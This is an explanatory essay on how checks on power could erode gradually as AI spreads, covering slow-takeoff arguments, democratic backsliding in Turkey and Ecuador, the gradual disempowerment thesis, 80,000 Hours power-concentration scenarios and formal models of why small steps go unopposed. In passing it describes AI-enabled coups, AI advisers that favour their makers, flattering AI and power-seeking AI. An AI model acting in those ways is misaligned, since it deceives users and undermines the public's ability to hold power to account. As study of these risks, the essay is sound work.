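# Gradual erosion of checks on power as a route to AI-enabled power concentration

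## The claim that slow AI progress protects checks on power

Checks on power are whatever lets other people limit a powerful actor, such as laws, courts, elections, rival fortunes, a workforce that can refuse to work, and a free press. Power is concentrated when a small group makes the important political decisions and others can no longer restrain it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help bring this about quickly or slowly. The quick route is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the people whose help it would once have needed. In the slow route, a government or company gains power a little at a time, through a larger surveillance database, a court with fewer powers, or a ministry that cannot work without one supplier's software, and each gain looks minor when it happens.

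How much people worry about gradual erosion of checks on power often depends on how fast they expect takeoff to be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last from months to a couple of years, and a slow one would last many years or decades. Many people think a slow takeoff would be safe, at least with respect to political power, because courts, legislatures, voters and rivals would have time to respond. Good evidence supports parts of that view, but the view also rests on assumptions that its holders seldom state.

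### Three kinds of checks

Formal checks are rules that someone enforces, such as a judge who cancels a building permit that a mayor gave to a friend. Material checks exist because money, labour and force are spread among many people. If refuse collectors strike, the council has to bargain with them, regardless of who is legally in charge. Informational checks are people's access to facts and their freedom to publish them, as when a local paper prints the council's expense claims.

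All of these checks are partial, and powerful people get away with a good deal under any of them. But the checks support one another, so losing one makes the others easier to lose. The judge hears about the permit only because somebody found the document and could pay a lawyer. The newspaper survives because it has advertisers the mayor does not control, and because a court would throw out an attempt to close it. If those advertisers leave, the newspaper becomes more cautious. Fewer permits then reach a judge, and voters have less to hold against the mayor at the next election. AI most directly affects the material checks, because a state or employer that automates work depends on fewer people. The gradual disempowerment thesis starts from this point. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises it as the claim that people can lose control of their civilization slowly and quietly, without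 being conquered by a machine.

Checks on power can weaken quickly or slowly, whether or not anyone intends it. An elected leader can spend ten years carrying out a plan to escape all restraint. Checks can also weaken quickly without anyone intending it, for instance if technology transforms in one year what voters can revisit only every four years.

### The case for slow progress

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan make the most developed case for the reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and predict that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, along with any changes in firms, norms and laws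 it requires), and argue that each has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around the production line.

Caution further slows the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic, which did well in the company's own validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed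 antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

This argument does not require AI itself to improve slowly. Capabilities are advancing fast at present, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say their thesis allows for this. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, and that the long chain from capability to effect gives institutions "many points of leverage". So "slow" can mean slow technical progress or slow uptake, and either would give institutions more time. The economist Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, gives a reason to expect slow uptake in government in particular. Less productive sectors, he argues, tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and many of them are governmental or depend on subsidies and will not adopt AI quickly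 or well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects rapid change, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. The two sides could settle this dispute about speed without addressing whether slowness would protect anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan write mainly about the economy and catastrophic risks, so the argument about political power is an extension of theirs. Its strongest form is roughly that a government that wants to use AI to escape its limits cannot do so everywhere at once. It starts in one agency, with a system that makes mistakes, and officials, reporters and the people it affects learn about those mistakes while the system is still small. Regulators then respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, they introduced new curbs, including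 circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far.

Slow progress also gives rivals time to catch up. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the most capable AI models at most a few months ahead of those open to everybody, which would leave no single group with a long monopoly. Courts have time to rule as well. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and later executive decisions rolled the restrictions back. And a fifteen-year takeoff would include several national elections in almost any democracy.

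### What the view concedes

Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of the view that AI progress will be slow, already count the loss of checks on power among AI's likely harms. They expect the downsides of AI to mirror those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality. Their essay also lists large risks that fall short of catastrophe, including concentration of power, the decline of the free press, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, and they cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference under the same title as the essay, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism"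 rather than superintelligence. He names the free press, an informational check, and equitable labour markets, a material one, among the foundations of democracy that need protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan make two further concessions in their May 2026 essay. One is that people who want to do harm with AI don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it, which is a slow process. They have cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but the same applies to an executive who wants to watch a few thousand journalists, judges and opposition organisers. The executive can do this before the economy has been rebuilt around AI, and may need only one office and one contract. The courts and auditors that would have to supervise that office are the kind of institution that Cowen expects to adopt new tools late.

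The other concession is about how well normal policymaking works. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They find that the US government has done little of this, and they blame "sclerosis", the accumulation of veto points and procedure over decades. As a result, they write, many people come to see unilateral executive action as the way out. This is a problem for the claim that slow progress protects checks on power. If legislatures respond to AI too slowly even when they have years, their delay becomes an argument for handing the matter to the executive, the branch that most needs restraint.

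### How elected leaders remove checks slowly

Political scientists have for years studied the slow removal of checks in countries where AI played no part, and they usually call it democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term broadly, for any case in which the state weakens or eliminates the institutions that sustain a democracy, and divides it into six varieties.

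| Variety | What happens | Trend since the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Classic coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive and set no end to their rule | Falling |
| Executive coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution in a single move | Falling |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify counts | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Coup-makers oust an elected government and promise new elections | Rising as a share of successful coups |
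| Executive aggrandizement | An elected executive weakens the checks on itself one by one | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day | Rising |

Later writers tend to reserve "backsliding" for the piecemeal weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government, which is what it means from here on. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, object that "sliding" sounds involuntary, although leaders weaken institutions on purpose, and that "back" suggests a return to an earlier regime, although a country may be moving toward a new one. They prefer "autocratization", which covers any substantial fall in a country's level of democracy, sudden or gradual.

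Executive aggrandizement, Bermeo's term, is the variety that matters most for the slow-progress claim. The same leader stays in office and the process takes years, whereas a classic coup breaks the law and replaces the executive on a particular day. The defining feature of executive aggrandizement is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can say the people asked for it.

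Turkey is Bermeo's main example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. A 2004 revision of the penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over appointments to the body that oversees judges and over the inspectors who discipline them, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. The material and informational checks weakened together. Many Turkish media companies belong to holding groups that depend on government contracts, and during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 more than eighty journalists lost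 their jobs.

Rafael Correa's route in Ecuador had even clearer popular support. In a referendum, 82 percent of voters backed his plan for a constitutional assembly, which sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, which voted in December 2015 to abolish presidential term limits.

Yet Bermeo thinks gradual erosion is better than what it replaced, because it is less likely to turn violent and leaves some institutions standing that can correct the others. She argues that power "can be clawed back" while some electoral competition survives. Writing at the end of 2015, she pointed to Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and to Ecuador, where Correa had announced that he would not run again. Slow erosion made recovery possible in both countries but did not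 guarantee it. Ecuador's voters restored term limits in 2018, while Venezuela's government stripped the new legislature of its powers within two years.

### Four premises

The claim that slow progress is safe holds only if four things are true, and the sections that follow test each of them:

1. People notice the harmful steps.
2. Those who notice can still act.
3. Each step can be undone.
4. The checks themselves stay intact in the meantime.

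Harms such as a market crash or a missed case of sepsis are easy to notice, and the institutions involved wanted to fix the faults that caused them. That motive is missing when the person who gains from a change also controls the response to it. According to Bermeo, changes to electoral commissions, district boundaries and voter registration may be too obscure to draw crowds into the street. Established democracies alter such rules all the time, so a bad motive is hard to prove. AI adds a further difficulty, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because its social effects are much harder to foresee than its technical progress. AI companions, for example, surprised most observers.

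Even when people notice piecemeal changes, Bermeo finds, their resistance tends to be piecemeal too. Judges and journalists protest first, and the government can dismiss them as special interests or as tools of a discredited old order. Opponents often have no single outrage to rally around, and the leader usually has a majority or close to one. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), drawing on sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, likewise hold that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. A blatant act can have the opposite effect. Lührmann and Lindberg recall that when President Jammeh of Gambia refused to accept his defeat in the 2016 election, neighbouring countries sent troops and he went into exile. They argue that subtler tactics, such as harassing the media or undermining the independence of election authorities, give opponents at home and abroad fewer such openings.

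Even the cases that Kapoor and Narayanan choose are mixed evidence that steps can be undone. The controls on encryption were lifted, but terrorism after the invention of dynamite spurred an expansion of government surveillance, which they cite as an increase in state power that people accepted. Some steps also make their author harder to remove or their effects harder to reverse, which political scientists call entrenchment. The power to appoint most of a constitutional court's judges is a clear example, because that court would hear any challenge to that power.

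The argument that slow progress gives people time to respond depends on the checks staying intact. People notice abuses through a free press, act on them with their own money and organisations, and undo them through courts and elections. If these checks weaken while AI spreads, people become less able to respond to each new abuse, so more time does not give them a better chance of stopping it. Erdoğan's opponents had twelve years between his government's first election victory and its removal of the three thousand judges, but they failed to prevent the removals.

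## Arguments that small steps can add up to concentrated power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that checks on power could also weaken without anyone wanting it, unlike in Turkey, where the government deliberately removed three thousand judges. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work, that need fades, and powerful people have much less reason to respect votes and legal rights. It would be enough for companies, ministries and households to keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better.

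### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. They call this alignment, the word AI researchers use for whether an AI system does what people want. People maintain it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. But institutions also depend on people, and this dependence protects people even when they do nothing. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than people's deliberate efforts, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

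If institutions come to rely less on human labour and thought, the protection that this reliance gives people weakens. Deliberate methods such as strikes weaken too, because a strike achieves little once the employer can get the work done without the strikers. Where an institution already profits from harming people, AI will help it do so more effectively. Losses in one part of society then spread to other parts, until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

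The best evidence that dependence matters comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens may find it easier to ignore them, but strong checks can survive if they are in place before the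 money arrives. However, even oil states need human soldiers, police and officials, and AI could replace some of those too.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct them. If they have misjudged how well institutions serve people, the rest of their argument needs to be re-examined, including the remedies.

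### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. People therefore matter to the economy as both buyers and workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. If AI can make those decisions too, displaced workers may have no better jobs to move into, and without wages they would also matter less as buyers.

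Competition would push firms to let AI make more decisions even if their managers had doubts, because a firm that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. People may also stop preparing for work that they expect AI to take. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85 percent of entrants. A student who reads about this is less likely to learn to code. If enough students make the same choice, the program might beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving.

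Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, machines make a growing share of economic decisions while people stay comfortable or even get richer, through investments or government payments. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is worse, but people are less likely to notice harmful steps toward relative disempowerment in time, because rising incomes would hide their loss of influence.

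By culture, Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI weakens that limit because it can produce and spread content itself. Their example is Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a Meta model would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that culture could escape human control. The more immediate concern for checks on power is that people learn what governments and companies are doing through media that AI systems increasingly select and write.

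States depend on people for taxes, security and running the legal system. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and productive, but it would gain much less from this if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Soldiers and police come from the population they control, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so even a dictator has to avoid provoking them too far. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. Human officials and judges have always used their own judgment in applying the law. If AI drafts and interprets the rules, they may grow so complicated that people need AI to understand their own rights.

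Elections could continue, and politicians could still make the decisions on paper, while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how this reliance could become permanent. Institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck have a reason to let automated systems make the judgments that officials used to make. Officials then lose the skills they would need to question those systems, and eventually nobody can take that role back.

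### How a loss in one area spreads

States regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, so these areas might correct one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both legislation and public attitudes.

A fix in one area can also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Living standards recover, but the government no longer depends on taxes from its citizens, who now depend on payments it can threaten to cut off. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, its officials gain power over what people may say and read. If voters get more direct control over the state, so does whoever can shift public opinion. In a follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit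 complains that critics keep moving the problem from one area to another in this way. He writes that each answer is reasonable by itself, but the declining need for people weakens the economy, culture and the state at once.

The income example shows persuasively who would depend on whom, but dependence does not always make people weak. Carvalho himself doubts that any American government could dismantle Social Security, the public pension scheme, even though he considers it unsustainable. Retired people live partly on state money and do no paid work, but they still get their way because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because the state still needs the rest of the population. No state has yet had most of its adults in the position of pensioners, so the history of welfare cannot settle the disagreement.

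### How power could end up with a few people

A general loss of human influence could become power concentration if a small group owns or commands the machines that do the work. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers this possibility. It starts from the premise that large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need, and the leaders with the best AI would gain the most.

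80,000 Hours describes three ways in which this could turn into political power:

- **Power grabs.** A group uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, as in an AI-enabled coup.
- **Economic forces.** A company or country becomes rich enough to influence or bypass governments, or governments come to live on revenue from AI companies and lose their financial reason to serve voters.
- **Epistemic interference.** People lose the ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it, through secrecy, manipulation or AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

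Each small step toward concentrated power makes the others easier. A very rich company can buy political influence, and a public that cannot tell what the company is doing will not stop it. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government puts the industry under a council of officials and executives, and Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal tax. When the president proposes to block a merger involving Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives could seize control openly but have no need to.

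That scenario begins with a sudden leap in capability, and some of the profile's other mechanisms also depend on speed. Elections would come too late to matter only if change were very fast, and one developer could outgrow the rest of the world only if it pulled far ahead. But other mechanisms could work slowly. A government could lose its financial interest in voters over thirty years, and a slightly biased AI adviser could be in use for just as long.

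Carvalho describes a route that depends less on a sudden lead. Governments fear falling behind China and badly want economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. Then the state finances the leading companies, favours some over others and guards their models against theft. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership the AI complex. State backing gives its members cheap capital, which they use to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that build on their models. Customers that have dismissed staff and reorganised around AI can't easily refuse a price rise. As income tax revenue falls and more people need welfare, the government has to bargain with the AI sector, which gains a say in public spending. Eventually the companies can punish opponents by denying them the best models. Carvalho expects all this to happen "less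 by grand design than through myopic step-by-step adaptation", and each step has a justification that many voters would accept.

Carvalho then asks why anyone at the top would share the proceeds. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes, which would have stopped production. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and run its household. The family pays no wages and sells nothing, so the state has little to tax, and the family has no material interest in whether anyone else can read or see a doctor. He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

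Cheap AI would make part of Carvalho's story less likely, because AI companies could hardly coerce anyone by withholding it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model in 2024 for under six million dollars, and Carvalho thinks its next release, in January 2025, made it much more plausible that advanced AI will be inexpensive to build. Profits might then flow to firms that sell applications, as they flowed to Google and Amazon rather than to the makers of internet equipment. But cheap AI replaces workers just as well as expensive AI does, so rich and poor would still stop depending on each other.

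### Whether leaders would lose power too

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose. He argues that people without wages can still own shares and have AI invest for them, and that governments can tax any money AI systems earn. The income therefore goes to human owners, though they are a small fraction of humanity. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies number perhaps a few dozen. If AI reliably does what they want, each will have an adviser that truthfully warns them of any coming loss of control, and a group that small should be able to make a deal. Davidson guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

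Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so people who live on investments rely more on the state. A commenter replying on his behalf added that someone who loses their savings can recover only if they can still earn a wage. Kulveit also doubts that the people nominally in charge of large institutions control them. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no real say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, even though they owned the land and had the political connections.

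These examples show that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but they are weaker evidence that people lose power quietly. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed and a rebellion removed James II before later kings gave up power peacefully. Power also became less concentrated when those kings and landowners lost it, because more people gained a share.

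Davidson's objection affects who would keep power more than whether most people would lose it. He finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how a few owners and officials could keep their influence while everyone else loses it to market competition and cultural change. Kulveit's reply warns more specifically about whom government AI systems will serve. If they serve the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as a president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, though Kulveit expects citizens and officials to fight that.

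Davidson also argues that a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and that people will have powerful AI to help them solve it. He would therefore leave most of the work until later and concentrate now on coups and on AI that seeks power for itself, because these may leave no time to respond. But extra time helps less if checks weaken in the meantime, as they did in Turkey, and AI advisers help only people who can get truthful ones. When he tried to build the best case against his own view, Davidson found it plausible that companies would sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and that people would dismiss the remaining warnings as attacks.

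### What people can do while their work still matters

Workers may gain bargaining power before they lose it. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. While some tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, so the work becomes more valuable. The TUC, Britain's union federation, thinks workers have this power now, as it says in the title of *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now*. The think tank IPPR, in *Strike while AI is hot*, also wants to rebuild worker power immediately, with benefits that workers could spend on union membership and legal help.

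A slow takeoff would lengthen this period, which is an advantage because workers could use the time to win rights, a share in the ownership of AI or limits on what the state may automate. But people earning good wages are harder to persuade that they are about to become dispensable. And once workers lose their bargaining power, only courts and voters could enforce whatever they had won.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, because their model includes feedback that worsens the slide but none that counters it. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers whom AI now threatens are often highly skilled,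 so they may organise better than the weavers did. Jedlička also thinks countries will diverge, with the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems absorbing shocks that cause turmoil elsewhere. This counts against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

Resistance seems likely, but Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. The concessions that Carvalho describes, such as the vote and the welfare state, came when factories still needed many workers. That pattern fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since protest by people whom machines have already replaced may achieve less than protest by people who can stop production. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to use AI to predict unrest and shut it down.

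80,000 Hours gives its own reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may turn out less capable than people expect, or may not speed up AI research much, so that no developer keeps a long lead. Commercial competition could make good models available to everyone. If people distrust AI, they will use it less, and would-be dictators may hesitate to rely on systems that could turn against them. Above all, most people stand to lose from extreme concentration, including most of those who are powerful today, and voters, journalists and civil society will fight to keep their influence if they can tell what is going on. However, 80,000 Hours' account of epistemic interference gives reason to doubt that they will be able to tell. It regards extreme concentration as far from certain, but still ranks the problem among the world's most pressing.

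### How much depends on AI that replaces most workers

Much of the argument concerns a future in which AI does most human work, but Carvalho expects that widespread use of existing or imminent systems could cause some of the damage.

| Check on power | What present AI makes possible | What would require AI that replaces most human work |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | AI companies win exemptions and influence because governments want growth | Governments live mainly on revenue from AI |
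| Strikes | Employers automate some jobs and threaten to automate others | Employers can run without staff |
| Soldiers and police who may refuse orders | Fewer officers can watch more people | Rulers can keep order without human forces |
| Courts and officials | Officials use AI to draft and interpret rules | Hardly any human can run or check the system |
| Public knowledge | AI advisers can favour the companies that built them | Nothing further |

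The first steps of Carvalho's AI complex require only a widespread belief that AI will be important. He cites Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. These steps can weaken particular checks, but they don't make the population dispensable. The stronger claims, that strikes become useless and that rulers lose any reason to care whether people are healthy or educated, require AI and robots that can replace most workers.

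Partial automation is also dangerous. A government that wants to escape its limits could use AI to replace the few workers best placed to stop it, such as police who might refuse to break up a protest or clerks who might leak a list of names. The rest of the country would still work and pay taxes, and could still strike, but fewer people inside the government would be able to refuse an order or warn the public.

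## Formal models of why each step goes unopposed

When a leader removes checks on power one at a time, most citizens stand to lose, and they usually get several chances to object. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, describe the puzzle of why people who will end up much worse off do not react in time to the steps that take them there. Game theory offers some answers. A game-theoretic model specifies who can act, in what order, and what each of them wants and knows. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Such a model can establish whether sensible people with ordinary motives could let a democracy fail, and under what conditions, but not how real voters or judges behave.

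### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Police can arrest a thousand protesters, but a million may bring down the government, so someone who is angry at the government has a reason to stay at home unless they expect many others to come out. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Officials respect the limits on their power when it is in their interest, which usually means when they expect citizens to react together to a breach.

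Citizens have to agree on what counts as a breach before they can react together, and their different situations make this hard without someone to organise them. Suppose a government closes a newspaper read mostly in cities and raises subsidies for farmers in the same month. The farmers also lose a check on the government, but they may not see it that way, and the city readers are too few to win alone.

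Small, ambiguous steps make agreement harder still. If a president cancels an election, everyone sees the breach and knows that others see it too. If the president changes how the electoral commission recruits its staff, some citizens will see a power grab and others a routine administrative reform, so those who see a power grab cannot count on the others to oppose it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that even organised defenders of democracy often disagree about whether such steps are a threat at all.

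### Twenty small steps

Suppose that in a hypothetical country, each step removes 5 percent of the remaining capacity to check the leader. Citizens disagree about small losses but agree about large ones, so they unite against a step only when it removes at least 10 percent. After twenty steps, about 36 percent of the original capacity is left (0.95 to the twentieth power), and citizens have not united against any of them. They would have united immediately against a leader who tried to remove the same 64 percent at once.

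Now suppose citizens compare the present with the starting point instead of with the previous step, and object when the total loss reaches 10 percent.

| Steps taken | Capacity left | Alarm at a single loss of 10%? | Alarm at a total loss of 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No | No |
| 2 | 90% | No | No |
| 3 | 86% | No | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | No | Yes |
| 20 | 36% | No | Yes |

Under the cumulative rule, the alarm sounds at the third step, when courts, reporters and unions can still do a lot. A leader who knew the rule would probably stop after two steps, with slightly less than a tenth of the checks gone.

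The rule works only if the starting point stays fixed. If every new parliament measures from the situation it inherited, and the leader takes two steps per parliament, each parliament sees a loss of 9.75 percent and doesn't object. After ten parliaments the country is again down to 36 percent. The rule also requires somebody to add up changes as different as a new media law and a reshuffled court, and to decide which of them did harm. Courts are badly placed to do this because they mostly rule on one case at a time.

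Citizens who protest too readily can also make a power grab more likely. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of formal models, describes a model by Miller in which an opposition leader sees imperfect evidence of wrongdoing by the incumbent and can call citizens out to protest. Because the opposition leader takes office if the protest succeeds, they are tempted to raise false alarms, especially when citizens are more willing to turn out. An incumbent who expects protests even after behaving well has less reason to behave well.

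Opponents may also let a step pass because it would do too little damage to justify fighting it. In the general framework that Grillo and colleagues use to compare the models, a court or opposition party decides whether to resist a leader's initiative. Resisting always takes resources and only sometimes succeeds. In an invented example, a lawsuit costs 10 and has a 50 percent chance of success. Suing over an initiative that would do 100 worth of damage makes sense, because it prevents 50 on average. Suing over one that would do 5 worth of damage prevents only 2.5 on average, which is less than the lawsuit costs. A leader who splits the large initiative into twenty small ones may therefore face no lawsuits at all. The opposition would do better to treat all twenty as one plan and fight the first, but to do that it has to know that nineteen more are coming.

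### When citizens cannot tell what the leader wants

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models citizens' uncertainty about a leader's plans. A government proposes an institutional reform that could later let it act against the rule of law, and citizens then decide whether to replace the government. In Grillo and colleagues' version, the government is one of two types, and only it knows which. An ideologue wants a radical policy change, perhaps on immigration, and would use the new powers for nothing else. A closet autocrat wants the same policy but also wants power for its own sake. Citizens would like some policy change but dislike what a closet autocrat would do with the reform.

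Citizens keep the government in office if its reform is no larger than a certain size. They tolerate a larger reform if they think closet autocrats are rare, or if they badly want the policy to change. In one equilibrium, closet autocrats and other governments both propose the largest reform that citizens will accept. Citizens then can't tell from the proposal which type they have, and some regret keeping the government when it turns out to be autocratic.

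Each step can go unopposed even when citizens are strongly committed to democracy. They could protect themselves by tolerating only very small reforms, but then a sincere government could not give them the policy they want. A record of earlier steps might help, since a government that keeps asking for more power after it has its policy is more likely to be a closet autocrat. But if citizens wait for that evidence, their checks on the government will be weaker by the time they get it.

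### When citizens know and still go along

In Luo and Przeworski's model, citizens understand what the incumbent is doing. In each round, the incumbent can tilt future elections, for example by redrawing districts, and voters decide whether to support the incumbent or a challenger. At the start, voters can remove the incumbent whenever they like, but each round of tilting raises the chance that the incumbent stays in power after losing their support.

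Challengers vary from round to round. Some want what the voters want, and others are more extreme than the incumbent in the opposite direction. Voters in this model value democracy only because it may let them choose a better politician later, so when the current challenger is bad, they have to choose between better government now and more choice in the future.

Luo and Przeworski describe two ways democracy can break down. In the first, which they call "populism", the incumbent is so appealing, or good challengers are so rare, that voters see little use in being able to replace the incumbent, and they knowingly consent to the incumbent tilting elections. In the second, which they call "polarization", voters oppose the incumbent no matter who the challenger is, so the incumbent can stay in office only by tilting elections and has no support to lose by doing so.

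In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy survives between these extremes, when opposing politicians are "neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens". Even then, voters have to let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office, so a rule against every small advantage would not keep democracy safe. An alarm that tracked cumulative erosion would also do little to prevent either kind of breakdown, because voters under populism already know how much they have given up, and voters under polarization already want the incumbent gone but lack a way to remove them.

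### When backing down makes a leader more popular

Leaders can even gain from steps that most citizens notice and dislike. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) models an incumbent and citizens, most of whom oppose any weakening of democracy. The incumbent first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm, for instance by attacking the powers of parliament. Citizens then form expectations about how bad things will get. The incumbent either escalates or partly retreats, and citizens judge the result in part by whether it is better or worse than they expected.

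A challenge lowers citizens' expectations, so a partial retreat comes as a relief. The relief can leave the incumbent with more support than if there had been no challenge at all, even though some of the damage remains. Grillo and Prato find that some incumbents will choose to challenge and retreat when

η ≥ δ / (2 − δ)

Here η (eta) is the weight that citizens give to relief or disappointment, relative to their ordinary judgment of what the incumbent did, and δ (delta) is the damage that remains after a retreat, as a share of the damage from full escalation. If half the damage remains, δ is 0.5 and η has to be at least one third. If only a tenth remains, an η of about 0.05 is enough. Strong courts and legislatures lower δ by limiting the harm that a retreating leader does, but this also makes it easier for the leader to benefit from citizens' relief. When η is below the threshold, any incumbent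 who challenges a norm escalates fully.

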